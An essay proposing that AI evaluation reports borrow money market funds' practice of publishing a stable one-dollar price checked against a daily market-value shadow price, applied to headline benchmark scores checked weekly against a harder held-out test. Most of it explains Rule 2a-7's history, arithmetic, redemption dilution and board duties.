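# Amortized-cost pricing with a market-value check as a model for AI evaluation reports

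## Stable prices in money funds and stable scores in AI reports

A money market fund is a mutual fund that lends out investors' cash for short periods and lets them withdraw it on any business day. Most of these funds price every share at exactly one dollar. They can do this because US rules let them value a security at its amortized cost instead of its current market price. Amortized cost is what the fund paid for the security, adjusted gradually until the borrower repays. As a check, the fund must also calculate a share's value at current market prices, and its board must take up the matter if the two share values differ too much.

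AI evaluation reports also tend to lead with one steady number, usually a model's accuracy on a well-known test. An evaluator could treat that number the way a money fund treats its one-dollar price. The evaluator would keep reporting it, run a harder test every week on questions the developer has never seen, and take an action decided in advance if the two scores diverged.

### Money market funds and the one-dollar share

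Money funds hold short-term debt from reliable borrowers. Typical holdings are Treasury bills, commercial paper (short-term IOUs, mostly from companies and banks) and repurchase agreements, in which a borrower sells securities for cash and promises to buy them back soon after. The funds pay the interest to shareholders as dividends. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the funds, and its investor bulletin *Money Market Funds* describes three main kinds. Government funds keep at least 99.5 percent of their assets in cash, government securities and repurchase agreements backed by cash or government securities. Prime funds buy corporate and bank debt. Tax-exempt funds mostly buy state and city bonds.

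Money funds spread in the late 1970s, when inflation was high and regulation capped the interest that banks could pay, according to *History of the Money Market Fund Rule* by the Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade body. Individuals, businesses, nonprofits and government agencies now use them to hold cash. On December 2, 2026, the funds held $8.08 trillion, including $6.69 trillion in government funds, by the Institute's count in EconoTimes' *Money Market Fund Assets Rise $96.74 Billion to $8.08 Trillion* (2026). Funds for institutions held $4.96 trillion and funds for individuals held $3.11 trillion. The Federal Reserve's *Funding Risks* attributes the recent growth to yields that were consistently more attractive than those on most bank deposits. Unlike bank deposits, fund shares have no federal deposit insurance.

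Why should anyone care that the price is exactly $1.00, and not $0.9998 on Tuesday and $1.0001 on Wednesday? The amounts are trivial, but the paperwork is not. The Investment Company Institute's *Money Market Funds in 2012* (2012) lists what the fixed price makes possible:

- Investors need not report a gain or loss to the tax authorities each time they sell a share.
- Companies can book the shares as "cash equivalents", with no running record of gains and losses.
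- Brokers can attach checks, cash-machine cards and same-day transfers to an account, since everyone knows the price in advance.
- Some trusts, insurers and local governments may, by law or by their own governing documents, put cash only into pools that aim for a stable value.

The Institute was lobbying against a plan to make all the funds float their prices, so its forecasts of economic harm warrant some skepticism, though the list of conveniences warrants less.

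*Net asset value*, or NAV, is a fund's assets minus its liabilities, divided by the number of shares. *Amortized cost* is the price paid for a security, adjusted in equal steps toward the amount it repays at maturity, so that a bill bought at 99 cents on the dollar reaches a dollar by the day it falls due. The *shadow price* is the NAV per share recomputed from current market values. The Investment Company Institute's *Pricing of U.S. Money Market Funds* explains that the name comes from the way this figure normally tracks, or shadows, the NAV based on amortized cost.

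The case for amortized cost is that high-quality, short-term debt held to maturity will eventually return to its amortized cost, whatever its market price does in between. The SEC (2010) restated this premise when it tightened its money-fund rule, Rule 2a-7. A dip in market value should therefore reverse by itself within weeks or months, provided the borrower pays and the fund does not have to sell early. Critics have called the method an "accounting gimmick" that hides changes in value, a charge the Investment Company Institute reports and disputes.

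*Money market funds*, the current rule in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, allows amortized cost only for government funds and for retail funds, which only individuals may own. These funds may use it only while their board believes that it fairly reflects the market-based value. They must post that market-based value on their websites every business day, to the fourth decimal place, so shareholders can see both numbers. Prime and tax-exempt funds for institutions must let their prices float, but on the December figures they hold only about 3 percent of the money. The rest is in funds that may keep the price at a dollar.

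### Benchmarks, headline scores and held-out tests

A benchmark is a standard exam for AI models. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) defines it as one or more datasets paired with a metric. In GSM8K, for instance, the dataset is a set of grade-school math word problems and the metric is the share of final answers that are correct. The evaluator gives the model every question, marks its answers against a key and reports a percentage. This percentage is called the *headline score* when it is the main published result.

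Some headline scores combine many tests, and two scores of 80 may have little in common if they weight those tests differently. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of AI safety benchmarks, lists some aggregate scores that count every part equally, some that weight parts by subject area, and some that weight them by difficulty.

Many decisions depend on these scores. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes how customers use them as a stand-in for abilities they cannot judge directly, investors use them to allocate capital, regulators and journalists use them as public signals, and developers use them to adjust training. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them under standardized protocols. Companies reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get the top score on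 a single benchmark, ARC-AGI, according to *Benchmarking is Broken*.

Readers of AI evaluation reports have their own reason to want stable scores. If the questions stay the same, readers can compare this spring's score with last autumn's, and buyers can compare two companies' models. They would lose those comparisons if the evaluator replaced the exam every week. But when an exam is fixed and public, the model may have seen the questions, which is a problem that a fund's price does not have.

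This is *contamination*, the presence of test questions or close equivalents in a model's training data. It can happen without cheating, because developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, where popular benchmarks also appear. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) treats contamination as typically unintentional and suggests using private benchmarks and benchmarks with continually refreshed content.

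How much harm contamination does depends on how the reader uses the score. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared models on original and paraphrased questions. The paper also tested this method on models deliberately trained on test items, and the method recovered the known amount of contamination. Among the widely used public models examined, contamination raised scores fairly evenly and left the rankings mostly intact. That is reassuring for someone choosing between two models, but much less so for someone who needs the absolute score, say to judge whether a model can do a job unsupervised.

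The older defense against a model that has merely memorized its material is a *held-out test*. In ordinary machine learning, a researcher splits a dataset at random, trains the model on one part and tests it on the other. Because the model wasn't trained on the second part, its accuracy there is a fair estimate of its accuracy on new cases. For a commercial language model, the equivalent is a set of questions and answers that the developer does not have. The *held-out measure* in the design below uses such a set, with questions harder than those in the headline benchmark, because strong models now get most questions right on many familiar tests. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that only the hardest items, which scarce experts have to write, still separate one strong model from another, and that keeping such items useful requires protected question pools and steady spending on renewal.

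A private test can be uncontaminated and still be a poor guide to what users get. In a simulated market, Dave and colleagues replaced public benchmarks with private ones and measured the gap between each score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best matched that benchmark. The gap shrank on most benchmarks and grew on a few, depending on which skills the private version rewarded. They offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses.

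### The design in four steps

With both vocabularies in hand, the design is short. It uses *side test* as the common name for the second measurement in either field.

1. **Publish the headline score.** The counterpart is the one-dollar share price at amortized cost. Both are the figure that most people see and act on. The fund's price is level because of the way the fund computes it; a headline score is level mainly because the questions do not change and evaluators seldom rerun a published test.
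2. **Run the harder held-out measure every week.** This plays the part of the shadow price, which funds calculate at least daily. A shadow price revalues the very securities behind the one-dollar figure. The held-out measure puts different questions to the same model.
3. **Compute the gap.** In a fund the *gap* is the difference between the share price and the shadow price, in *basis points*, or hundredths of one percent. In an AI report it is the headline score minus the held-out score, in percentage points.
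4. **Act when the gap passes a threshold.** The *threshold* in the money-fund rule is 50 basis points, half a cent on a one-dollar share. Beyond it the board must promptly consider what to do, and one option is to reprice the shares away from a dollar, which the industry calls "breaking the buck". The evaluator's counterpart might be to rerun the headline test, attach a warning to the score or withdraw it.

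Suppose a fund reports $1.0000 while its shadow price is $0.9985. The gap is 15 basis points, and nothing happens. A month later the shadow price is $0.9940, the gap is 60 basis points, and the board has to meet. Now suppose a model has a headline score of 90 percent and scores 70 percent on the held-out measure in the week of publication. This 20-point difference is the *baseline gap*, and it isn't a problem because the held-out test is harder. The evaluator counts a rise of 5 points above the baseline as a *breach*. The developer then updates the model but keeps the product name, and the held-out score falls to 64 percent. The published score is still 90 percent, but the gap is now 26 points, which is a breach because it is 6 points above the baseline.

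The example also shows where the analogy is weakest. The gap between a fund's amortized cost and its market value tends to return to near zero because the debt falls due and the borrower repays. A headline score and a held-out score have no repayment date to bring them back together, and an evaluator has to estimate the baseline gap between them. The analogy therefore has to do without repayment or find a substitute for it.

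### Earlier proposals

Two searches of arXiv, the preprint server where most AI research appears, found no proposal to apply money-fund pricing to AI evaluation. The searches did not cover blogs, forums or company documents, so an earlier version may well exist. For now the design is a comparison that still needs testing, though several of its parts have precedents.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* comes close to the first three steps. It recommends that leaderboards publish a second ranking, based on paraphrased questions, next to the standard one, and treat agreement between the two as an inexpensive certificate that contamination is not driving the comparison. It does not include a weekly schedule or a duty to respond. *CleanScore* (2026) estimates the gap between a single model's accuracy on the public wording of a question and its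 accuracy on independently written versions that need the same answer and reasoning. The two forms are meant to be equally hard, so the natural baseline for the gap is zero, as in a fund. However, the gap captures only part of contamination, because a model that has absorbed the substance of a question may also answer the rewrite correctly. A small gap therefore sets only a weak limit on contamination as a whole.

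*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) borrows a different idea from finance. It proposes a body modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US public companies. The new body would set standards for AI auditors, inspect them and penalize serious violations. The proposal leaves open how a published score should relate to a second measurement.

The nearest relative of the whole mechanism is older than any of these and has nothing to do with funds. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, describe an algorithm named Thresholdout. An analyst explores a training set freely and wants to know whether the patterns found there are real. For each quantity the analyst asks about, such as a classifier's accuracy, the algorithm computes the average on the training set and on a hidden holdout set. If

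|holdout average − training average| ≤ T + noise,

where T is a small threshold such as 0.01, the analyst simply gets the training figure back. If the difference is larger, the analyst gets the holdout figure with a little random noise added, and the algorithm deducts one from a fixed budget of such corrections. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Thresholdout reports the training-set result unless it differs from the holdout result by more than a set amount, which is almost the same arrangement as a money fund's. But it has a different aim. It reveals very little about the holdout set, to keep an analyst from gradually fitting results to it, whereas a fund publishes its shadow price. Thresholdout also responds to a large gap automatically, while a fund's board deliberates.

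Dwork and colleagues note that their guarantee holds whether the first figure comes from a training set or any other source, so a headline score could in principle serve as that figure. But the guarantee concerns the average over the population from which the holdout questions come. If those questions are deliberately harder, even an honestly reported headline score will differ from that average by the whole baseline gap, and the algorithm would flag it immediately unless someone had estimated that gap and subtracted it beforehand.

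## How amortized cost keeps the share price at one dollar

Following one security from purchase to repayment shows why a fund's amortized cost and market value normally come back together after they separate.

### One bill from purchase to repayment

Suppose a fund pays $9,900 for a Treasury bill that will repay its face value of $10,000 in 90 days. The bill pays no interest, so the whole return is the $100 difference, an annual yield of about 4.1 percent. Amortized cost spreads that $100 evenly over the 90 days, at about $1.11 a day. The fund values the bill at $9,933.33 on day 30, $9,966.67 on day 60 and $10,000 on day 90. It can calculate all three figures on the day it buys the bill, because later market movements don't affect them.

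Now let yields jump by one percentage point on day 30. Buyers can get 5.1 percent elsewhere, so nobody will pay $9,933 for this bill. Its price has to fall until it also yields 5.1 percent over its last 60 days:

10,000 ÷ (1 + 0.051 × 60/365) ≈ $9,917.

If yields then stay where they are, the two values run like this:

| Day | Amortized cost | Market value | Gap | Gap in basis points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
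| 30 (after the jump) | $9,933.33 | $9,916.92 | $16.41 | 16.5 |
| 60 | $9,966.67 | $9,958.29 | $8.38 | 8.4 |
| 90 | $10,000.00 | $10,000.00 | $0 | 0 |

The gap closes because the bill repays $10,000 however yields change. From day 30 to maturity, the market value rises $83.08 and the amortized cost rises $66.67, and the difference is the $16.41 gap. Shareholders earn 4.1 percent for those two months while the market offers 5.1 percent, so they take the loss as lower income instead of a lower share price.

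Amortized cost can also understate a security's value. In an SEC staff memo (1977), a fund pays $1,000 for a 180-day security that will repay $1,030. Thirty days later, yields have dropped from 6 to 5 percent. The security's market value is $1,009, but its amortized cost is $1,005.

The gap doesn't close harmlessly if the fund sells early or the borrower defaults. If withdrawals force the fund to sell the bill on day 30, it loses the $16.41 permanently. Now suppose the borrower was a company, not the Treasury, and it fails on day 30, leaving its creditors with 60 cents on the dollar. Straight amortization would keep adding $1.11 a day toward a $10,000 payment the fund will never receive, and the gap would be $4,000 on day 90.

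The SEC partly accepted the repayment argument when it adopted Rule 2a-7. In its Federal Register release (1983), it allowed amortized cost so long as the disparity with market value "remains minimal". It also told boards to take particular care once a fund had sold at a gain or loss, because the difference was then no longer just potential.

### From one bill to the share price

Under amortized cost alone, the bill gains $1.11 every day, so the share price of a fund full of such bills should rise slowly. The price stays at $1.00 because the fund also declares its net income as a dividend every day, a practice that the Investment Company Institute's *History of Rule 2a-7* (2012) describes as important but rarely noted. A declared dividend is money the fund owes its shareholders, so it cancels the day's gain.

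Daily dividends also prevent a small abuse. If the fund let income build up while the price stayed fixed, an investor could buy at a dollar just before a payout and collect income earned before they invested. When interest rates are negative, the fund has no income to pay out, and the current rule in the eCFR lets a stable-price fund cancel some of its shares to keep the price of the rest stable.

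For a whole portfolio, a simple approximation replaces the bill-by-bill calculation:

fall in market value ≈ average maturity in years × rise in yield.

The average is weighted by dollars, so equal amounts of 30-day and 90-day debt average 60 days. At 60 days, a one-point rise in rates lowers the fund's market value by 60/365 × 1 percent, or about 16 basis points. Rates would have to rise about three points to lower it by 50 basis points, the gap at which the board must consider acting. ICI's own modeling, in *Money Market Funds' "Shadow Prices" Fluctuate Regularly* (2011), similarly shows that short-term rates have to rise by more than 300 basis points in one day, with nothing else changing, to bring the market value down to $0.9950 a share.

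The one-day condition matters because a slower rise gives the fund time to collect on old debt and reinvest at the new yields. One-day jumps close to that size are very rare. In 29 years of data, ICI found only one day when rates rose by a full point, February 1, 1982. Rates moved by a quarter point or less on 98 percent of days between 1982 and 2010.

### The limits that come with the steady price

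That arithmetic depends on the 60 days. A fund that held ten-year bonds at amortized cost could report a steady price while its market value fell by several percent. So the rule lets a fund report a steady price only if it keeps its portfolio within set limits, and a fund outside those limits may not call itself a money market fund.

The cap on average maturity has tightened twice, as Jonathan Witmer, an economist at the Bank of Canada, recounts. Witmer (2012), in *Does the Buck Stop Here?*, gives the three caps, and the approximation above shows what each was worth:

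| Cap on average maturity | In force from | Cost of a one-point rise | Rise needed to lose 50 basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 1983 | 33 basis points | 1.5 points |
| 90 days | 1991 | 25 basis points | 2 points |
| 60 days | after the 2008 crisis | 16 basis points | 3 points |

Some notes have interest rates that reset every week or month. For the 60-day cap on average maturity, a fund may count such a note as maturing at its next reset. This is reasonable for interest-rate risk, because the reset brings the note's value back to about par, but the fund is still lending to the same borrower until the final date. The current rule therefore also caps a second average, which ignores the resets, at 120 days. No single purchase may have more than 397 days left to run.

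Maturity limits do little to reduce losses from default. The loss from a default is roughly the security's share of the portfolio times the fraction of its value lost. In ICI's example, a holding that makes up 1.25 percent of a fund loses 40 percent of its value, and the fund loses 50 basis points. If a downgrade instead raises the yield on a holding four times as large, 5 percent of the fund, by four percentage points, the fund loses only about 5 basis points.

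Five percent is also the most that a fund may normally put into one private issuer. At that size, a default that wiped out a tenth of the security's value would be enough to reach 50 basis points. The concentration limit is therefore not enough on its own, and the rule also requires every security to present "minimal credit risks". In 1983 the rule also required a high rating from a major rating service, or comparable quality if the security had no rating. The SEC removed the references to ratings in 2015, according to the Investment Company Institute. A fund now has to analyze the borrower, including its finances, sources of cash and ability to repay in a highly adverse situation.

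The last limits protect the assumption that the fund will hold its debt to maturity. A fund may not buy a less liquid asset if the purchase would leave it with under 25 percent of its assets in cash, Treasury debt and other holdings that turn into cash within a day. For holdings that turn into cash within a week, the minimum is 50 percent, and tax-exempt funds need to meet only this one. These holdings let a fund pay many departing shareholders before it has to sell anything below amortized cost.

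The rule first restricts what a fund may own, so the comparison with market value only has to catch what gets past the restrictions. An evaluator who published a steady headline score and ran a weekly side test, but set no limits on how far the model behind the score could change, would depend on the side test alone.

### From the 1977 objection to the 2014 reform

The limits resulted from a dispute that the SEC partly lost. The Investment Company Act of 1940 requires mutual funds to use market value when market quotations are readily available, and otherwise a "fair value" that the board determines in good faith. The first money fund, which opened in 1971, kept its share price at one dollar by valuing its holdings at market and rounding the result to the nearest cent, which hides any movement of less than half a cent. A fund using amortized cost followed in 1974. Its board reasoned that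 many short-term debts rarely trade, so amortized cost was a fair value for them.

The SEC objected in 1975 that it was "undesirable to determine value by a mechanical or automatic formula". Two years later its staff looked at 41 funds and found that 16, with $810 million, generally used amortized cost. The other 25, with $2.9 billion, used market values, though rounding kept the share price at $1.00 in nine of them.

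The staff's complaint was mainly about fairness. Investors buy and sell fund shares every day. If amortized cost overstates the portfolio's value, investors who sell receive more than their shares are worth, and those who stay bear the loss. If it understates the value, new investors pay too little, at the expense of existing holders.

The SEC staff used commercial paper rates from the two and a half years to mid-1975 to simulate funds that bought one security a week. With 60-day paper, amortized-cost and market-value pricing differed by less than half a cent on a $10 share over 13 weeks. With 90-day paper, they differed by about a cent. At 8 percent interest, the share earns only 20 cents in 13 weeks, so a one-cent difference turns an 8 percent return into 7.6 or 8.4 percent. The staff also had real figures from Fidelity Daily Income Trust, a fund that used market values. Over 17 one-month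 periods, an investor's return would have differed by about 17 percent on average depending on the method.

On this evidence, the staff proposed to allow amortized cost only for securities with 60 days or less to maturity. The SEC's economists did not support the cut-off because they thought it was stricter than necessary at some times and not accurate enough at others. That seems right, since the error depends on how much rates move as well as on maturity.

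The SEC adopted the 60-day line in May 1977 and also required more precise share prices, which ruled out rounding to the cent. Some funds complied and still showed a dollar. A fund whose market value had fallen to $0.9994 a share could hold back part of the day's dividend to reach $0.9995, then round up to $1.00. Many others applied for exemptions. The SEC granted temporary relief that November and held hearings on amortized cost from November 1978 to March 1979. The funds offered a settlement before the SEC announced a decision.

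The settlement order of August 1979 already contained most of the modern rule. A fund could use amortized cost if its board compared the result with market value and promptly considered action when the two differed by more than half of one percent. The fund could buy only high-quality debt with minimal credit risk and no more than a year to maturity, and it had to keep its average maturity to 120 days or less. ICI counts nearly 100 later exemptions based on this template. Rule 2a-7 made the template a general rule in July 1983, so funds no longer had to apply one by one.

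The 2014 reform barred institutional prime and tax-exempt funds from using amortized-cost pricing. The marked-up text of the SEC's *Rules and Regulations, Investment Company Act of 1940* replaces "any registered investment company" with government and retail funds, which may still use the method.

### Does the steady price mislead investors?

The industry's case begins with Dennis Beresford's argument that amortized cost suits any investor who intends to hold debt and collect the payments, and that money funds are such investors. Beresford is a former chairman of the board that writes US accounting standards, and ICI's *Paper Concludes Amortized Cost Is Appropriate for Money Market Funds* summarizes his argument. He accepts that funds sometimes suffer credit losses, but replies that every cost-based method has to allow for impaired assets, and that the market-value check exists to find them.

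The Institute collected weekly market values from 53 taxable funds that held a quarter of all taxable fund assets. From 2000 to 2010, a period that includes the 2008 crisis, the average for the prime funds among them stayed between $0.9980 and $1.0020, so the typical error was at most a fifth of a cent.

These figures show that amortized cost is usually accurate. They are less useful for judging the danger, because they are averages and a single fund in trouble barely changes an average. They also come from an industry group with a large stake in the answer.

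Critics care less about the usual size of the gap than about who ends up paying for it. Take a fund with 1,000 shares and assets worth $998. Each share is worth $0.9980, but the fund redeems at $1.00. If holders of 500 shares leave, they take $500, and the remaining 500 shares have $498 behind them, or $0.9960 each. The gap has doubled from 20 to 40 basis points although no asset lost any value. In general,

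new gap = old gap ÷ fraction of shares remaining.

A gap of 10 basis points therefore becomes 50 once 80 percent of the shares have been redeemed, which matches the Institute's modeling. The Institute also reports that between 1996 and 2010, weekly withdrawals exceeded 20 percent of a fund's assets in fewer than 1 percent of cases. This is only partly reassuring, because large withdrawals tend to come when market values have already fallen.

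Even in calm times, some investors may profit at others' expense. Witmer cites a 1984 paper in which Lyon estimated that traders who exploited stale money-fund prices cost the other shareholders about 10 basis points a year.

Critics also say that when the price never moves, investors come to expect no losses and count on the fund's parent company to cover any that occur. Gordon and Gandia (2014), in *Money Market Funds Run Risk*, describe these arguments but doubt that they explain much. An investor with $10 million in the fund gains at most $50,000 by leaving at $1.00 instead of $0.9950, which they call "not a trivial amount but not compelling". They add that investors would seldom know the true value in time, though this point is weaker now that stable-price funds post their market value every business day.

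### Withdrawals from stable-price and floating-price funds

If the steady price encourages investors to withdraw quickly, funds with a floating price should have smaller withdrawals in a crisis. Europe has had both kinds of fund for years, and two studies that compared them to test this idea reached different conclusions.

Witmer tracked daily flows at US and European funds in dollars and euros from 2006 to 2011, excluding government, municipal and very small funds. He defined a sustained outflow as a loss of more than 1 percent of a fund's assets on each of three consecutive days. Floating-price funds had sustained outflows about 1 percent of the time. Constant-price funds had them more often, and the difference widened sharply in September 2008, when the Reserve Primary Fund's share price fell below one dollar. The extra outflows that month were statistically significant in both currencies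 after adjusting for fund size, type of investor and stress in bank lending. Among dollar funds, they persisted when Witmer excluded all funds based in the US.

Constant-price funds also had more sustained inflows before the crisis, so their flows might simply be more volatile. But they did not have more sustained inflows during the crisis. The journal version of the paper, Witmer (2016), again found heavier net withdrawals from constant-price funds.

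Gordon and Gandia looked only at European funds in the week Lehman Brothers failed. They compared "stable" funds with "accumulating" funds, which add income to the share price instead of paying it out. The pricing type explained none of the difference in how fast funds lost money. A fund's yield before that week, which they take as a sign of portfolio risk, did matter, as did whether its parent was an investment bank.

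The disagreement may come partly from the comparison group. Gordon and Gandia acknowledge that accumulating funds do not fully float. Witmer points out that these funds may also use amortized cost, which would make their price rise smoothly and hide market losses, as a fixed one-dollar price does. Of the 262 French euro funds that Witmer classed as floating, 49 percent never fell in price. Comparing two groups that both contain amortized-cost funds would tend to show no difference, whatever the true effect. When Witmer reclassified every fund whose price never fell as constant-price, the effect for euro funds shrank but remained significant.

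So the steady price probably makes withdrawals worse in a panic, though neither study can rule out that different kinds of investors choose different kinds of funds. A floating price doesn't prevent runs either. Virtually all the funds in Gordon and Gandia's sample suffered a significant run, whichever way they priced their shares. They argue that much short-term debt hardly trades in a crisis, so even a floating price lags behind what the shares are worth, and investors who expect it to fall tomorrow have good reason to withdraw today.

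## How the market-value check is run

Paragraph (g)(1) of Rule 2a-7 sets out how a stable-price fund must compare its price with market value. Most of the paragraph is about measuring the gap between the two, with very little about closing it.

Under the current text in the eCFR, the board of a fund that uses amortized cost must adopt written procedures designed to hold the share price at a single value. The procedures must cover these steps:

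1. At least once a day, the fund calculates how far its NAV per share at market prices has moved from its amortized-cost price. The market figure comes from available quotations, or from a substitute that reflects current market conditions.
2. From time to time, the board reviews the size of the gap and the methods behind the calculation.
3. The fund keeps records of the calculations and of the board's reviews.
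4. If the gap exceeds half of one percent, the board must "promptly consider what action, if any," to take.
5. If the board believes that a gap of any size may cause material dilution or other unfair results, it must have the fund act to remove or reduce the harm, as far as is reasonably practicable. Dilution here means a loss to some shareholders because others bought or sold at the wrong price.

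So a breach of the half-percent threshold requires the board to consider whether to act, but does not by itself require the fund to reprice its shares, sell anything or close. Whether the board must act depends on its own judgment about unfairness, and even then it chooses the remedy.

### Putting a market value on the holdings

The comparison is useful only if the market figure is independent of amortized cost. In its 1983 Federal Register release, the SEC therefore told funds to use market-based values for every holding in this calculation, however soon it matured. The value should be what the fund would receive if it sold the holding now. If a bank would charge a penalty for withdrawing a deposit early, the fund has to deduct that penalty.

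For debts with no recent market price, the SEC accepted estimates, including values calculated from the yields on whole classes of securities. The quotations behind these estimates had to cover enough securities, of enough types and qualities, to represent each class in the portfolio. The board had to approve the method and check its accuracy periodically, even if an outside pricing service made the estimates. Because class-wide yields reflect commercial paper in general, they can miss trouble at a single borrower.

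The European Union's law on money market funds, *Regulation (EU) 2017/1131 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), requires a fund to value an asset with a model when market data are missing or poor, and it does not allow amortized cost as that model. An AI evaluator would need a similar rule against reusing the headline questions in the side test, since a test that reused them would partly be checking the headline score against itself.

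### From periodic to daily checks

Daily calculation is fairly recent. According to ICI, the 1979 settlement order asked boards to review the gap at intervals that were reasonable in current market conditions. The 1983 rule kept that standard. The SEC explained that the checks should be frequent enough for a board to learn of a change before it became material, which could mean every day in a volatile market and less often in a calm one. In 2010 the SEC still described the duty as periodic. So did CLS Blue Sky Blog (2014), a Columbia Law School site, shortly after the SEC adopted the reform that made funds publish the figure daily.

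Some funds evidently calculated their market value weekly before then, because the Investment Company Institute's sample for 2000 to 2010 consisted of weekly figures. S&P Global Ratings' *Principal Stability Fund Rating Methodology* (2016), which sets out criteria for judging whether a fund can hold its price, explicitly required a weekly check. A fund that calculated its market value less often could be rated no higher than BBm, the lowest grade short of failure. The manager also had to review the prices independently every week and get bids from at least two dealers on anything hard to price. Once the market value fell below $0.9985, S&P expected the fund to switch to daily pricing.

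But funds choose whether to seek a rating, and these criteria came out after the 2014 reform, so they don't show that US funds generally checked weekly in earlier decades. The old rule let the frequency of checks depend on market conditions, and practice probably varied.

### Why the threshold is half a cent

A market value of $0.9950, half a cent below $1.00, still rounds to $1.00 at the nearest cent, but $0.9949 rounds to $0.99.

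The 1983 rule let funds choose between amortized cost and penny rounding, the first money fund's method, which rounds market value to the nearest cent. A penny-rounding fund whose value fell below $0.9950 or rose above $1.0050 had to change its price to $0.99 or $1.01, or stop using the method and price its shares more exactly. The half-percent threshold holds an amortized-cost fund to the same range. Any value below $0.9950 is a breach, and the fund can't avoid one by rounding up, because it must calculate its market value to a hundredth of a cent.

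The 50-basis-point threshold is therefore partly an accident of the one-dollar share. As ICI points out, mutual funds traditionally sold shares at $10 and priced them to the nearest cent, so a 0.05 percent change in the portfolio would move the price. If money funds had kept the $10 share, the same reasoning would have produced a threshold of 5 basis points. In 1977, the SEC's benchmark for a material error was a tenth of a cent on a dollar, or 10 basis points. Fifty basis points is thus a poor guide to how large the gap can get before investors are treated unfairly. An AI evaluator has no equivalent of rounding to the nearest cent, and would have to set a threshold from data on how the two scores normally move.

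### How redemptions alone can cause a breach

Redemptions at $1.00 widen an existing gap and can push a fund past the threshold. Suppose a fund has one million shares and assets worth $996,000. Its shadow price is $0.9960, so its gap is 40 basis points, which is inside the threshold. Investors then redeem 40 percent of the shares at $1.00.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 1,000,000 | 600,000 |
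| Assets at market value | $996,000 | $596,000 |
| Shadow price | $0.9960 | $0.9933 |
| Gap in basis points | 40 | 67 |

The fund is now in breach. The investors who left took $400,000 for shares worth $398,400, and the extra $1,600 came from the investors who stayed. The breach begins once investors have redeemed more than 200,000 shares, a fifth of the fund. If all the redemptions happen on one day, the end-of-day calculation will show the breach only after the fund has paid out the money.

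Purchases have the opposite effect, so the gap can shrink even if the holdings haven't recovered. If investors had instead bought 600,000 new shares at $1.00, the fund would have had 1.6 million shares and $1,596,000, or $0.9975 a share. The gap would have narrowed from 40 to 25 basis points, and the new investors would have overpaid by $1,500.

The example also shows why the duty to prevent dilution has no numerical threshold. At 40 basis points, the board has no duty under the half-percent test. But if it expects heavy withdrawals, it may conclude that dilution is likely, and then it must act. The SEC said in 1983 that a board could reach this conclusion below half of one percent. The current rule also requires periodic stress tests, which estimate whether the fund could hold its price if, say, rates rose or a borrower defaulted while shareholders were withdrawing money. The board gets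 the results at its next regular meeting, or sooner if they warrant it.

### What a board can do

Earlier exemption orders had listed possible remedies. The SEC left the list out of the 1983 rule because it did not want to imply that other actions were inappropriate, but its release gave some examples:

- The fund can adjust its dividends. By keeping income that it would otherwise pay out, it adds to the assets behind each share.
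- It can sell securities before they mature, either to realize gains or losses or to shorten the portfolio's average maturity.
- It can redeem shares in kind, which means giving departing investors a slice of the portfolio instead of cash.

Redemption in kind would have prevented the dilution in the example. The departing investors would have received 40 percent of the holdings, worth $398,400, and each remaining share would still have been worth $0.9960.

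Holding back dividends works more slowly. At a yield of 4.1 percent, assets of $996,000 earn about $112 a day, so the fund would have to withhold dividends for about 36 days to make up its $4,000 shortfall. After the redemptions, the shortfall is still $4,000, but the smaller fund earns only about $67 a day and would need 60 days. Investors who receive no income for two months may well leave, which would widen the gap again.

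The SEC rejected several commenters' view that boards should have full discretion, even though the words "if any" seem to let a board wait. It regarded half of one percent as a material amount, so in all but highly unusual circumstances a larger gap may cause material dilution, and the board would then have to act. A board could not justify doing nothing by predicting that interest rates would move in its favor, because nobody can reliably forecast rates or know when withdrawals will surge.

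The SEC's one concession was that it would not automatically object if a board waited for the fund's securities to mature, though it would examine the decision closely. Waiting for maturity is more reasonable than waiting for rates to fall, because a sound borrower repays on a known date and rates may never fall.

The current rule requires stable-price funds, or the agents that process their transactions, to be able to sell and redeem shares at prices other than one dollar. A fund that has to give up the one-dollar price therefore can't cite outdated systems as a reason to keep it.

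A default has its own procedure, which applies even if the holding is too small to move the share price by 50 basis points. If a borrower materially defaults or becomes insolvent, the fund must dispose of the security as soon as it can do so in an orderly way, unless the board finds that selling would not be in the fund's best interests.

### Why the decision belongs to the board

An outside company, the investment adviser, usually runs a money fund's portfolio. It knows the securities better than the directors do, and some commenters in 1983 wanted it to be responsible for the safeguards. The SEC conceded that directors might lack technical expertise and would have to rely on the adviser for facts and advice. It still gave the final responsibility to the board, because the board was traditionally the fund's ultimate authority and the adviser's interests might conflict with the fund's. The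 SEC did not spell out the conflict, but an adviser whose fee depends on the fund's assets has a reason not to announce a loss that could drive investors away.

The adviser may do the daily work, but the SEC would not accept a board that only approved that work afterward. At a minimum, the directors had to know in advance how the adviser would do the job, satisfy themselves that the method was reasonable, give the adviser any guidance it needed and review its performance periodically. A board could rely on the adviser to report when the gap between amortized cost and market value reached a certain size only if it had reasonable grounds to believe that the monitoring was sound.

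When the gap exceeded half of one percent, the SEC required the board itself to choose the correction, though the adviser could carry it out. One commenter had proposed letting the adviser correct such a gap under guidelines the board had set beforehand. The SEC refused because it wanted the directors to review the fund's operations personally at a point it considered critical. It accepted advance guidelines for smaller gaps, and suggested "early warning systems" under which the board would meet once the market value deviated by some amount below the threshold.

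The current rule keeps this division. A board may delegate many of its determinations, including whether a security presents minimal credit risk, but not its duties under paragraph (g)(1). The fund must keep a written record of the board's deliberations and actions for at least six years, and the SEC may inspect it. The rule fixes in advance who must decide and when but leaves the response open, unlike an AI evaluation report that promises a particular response.

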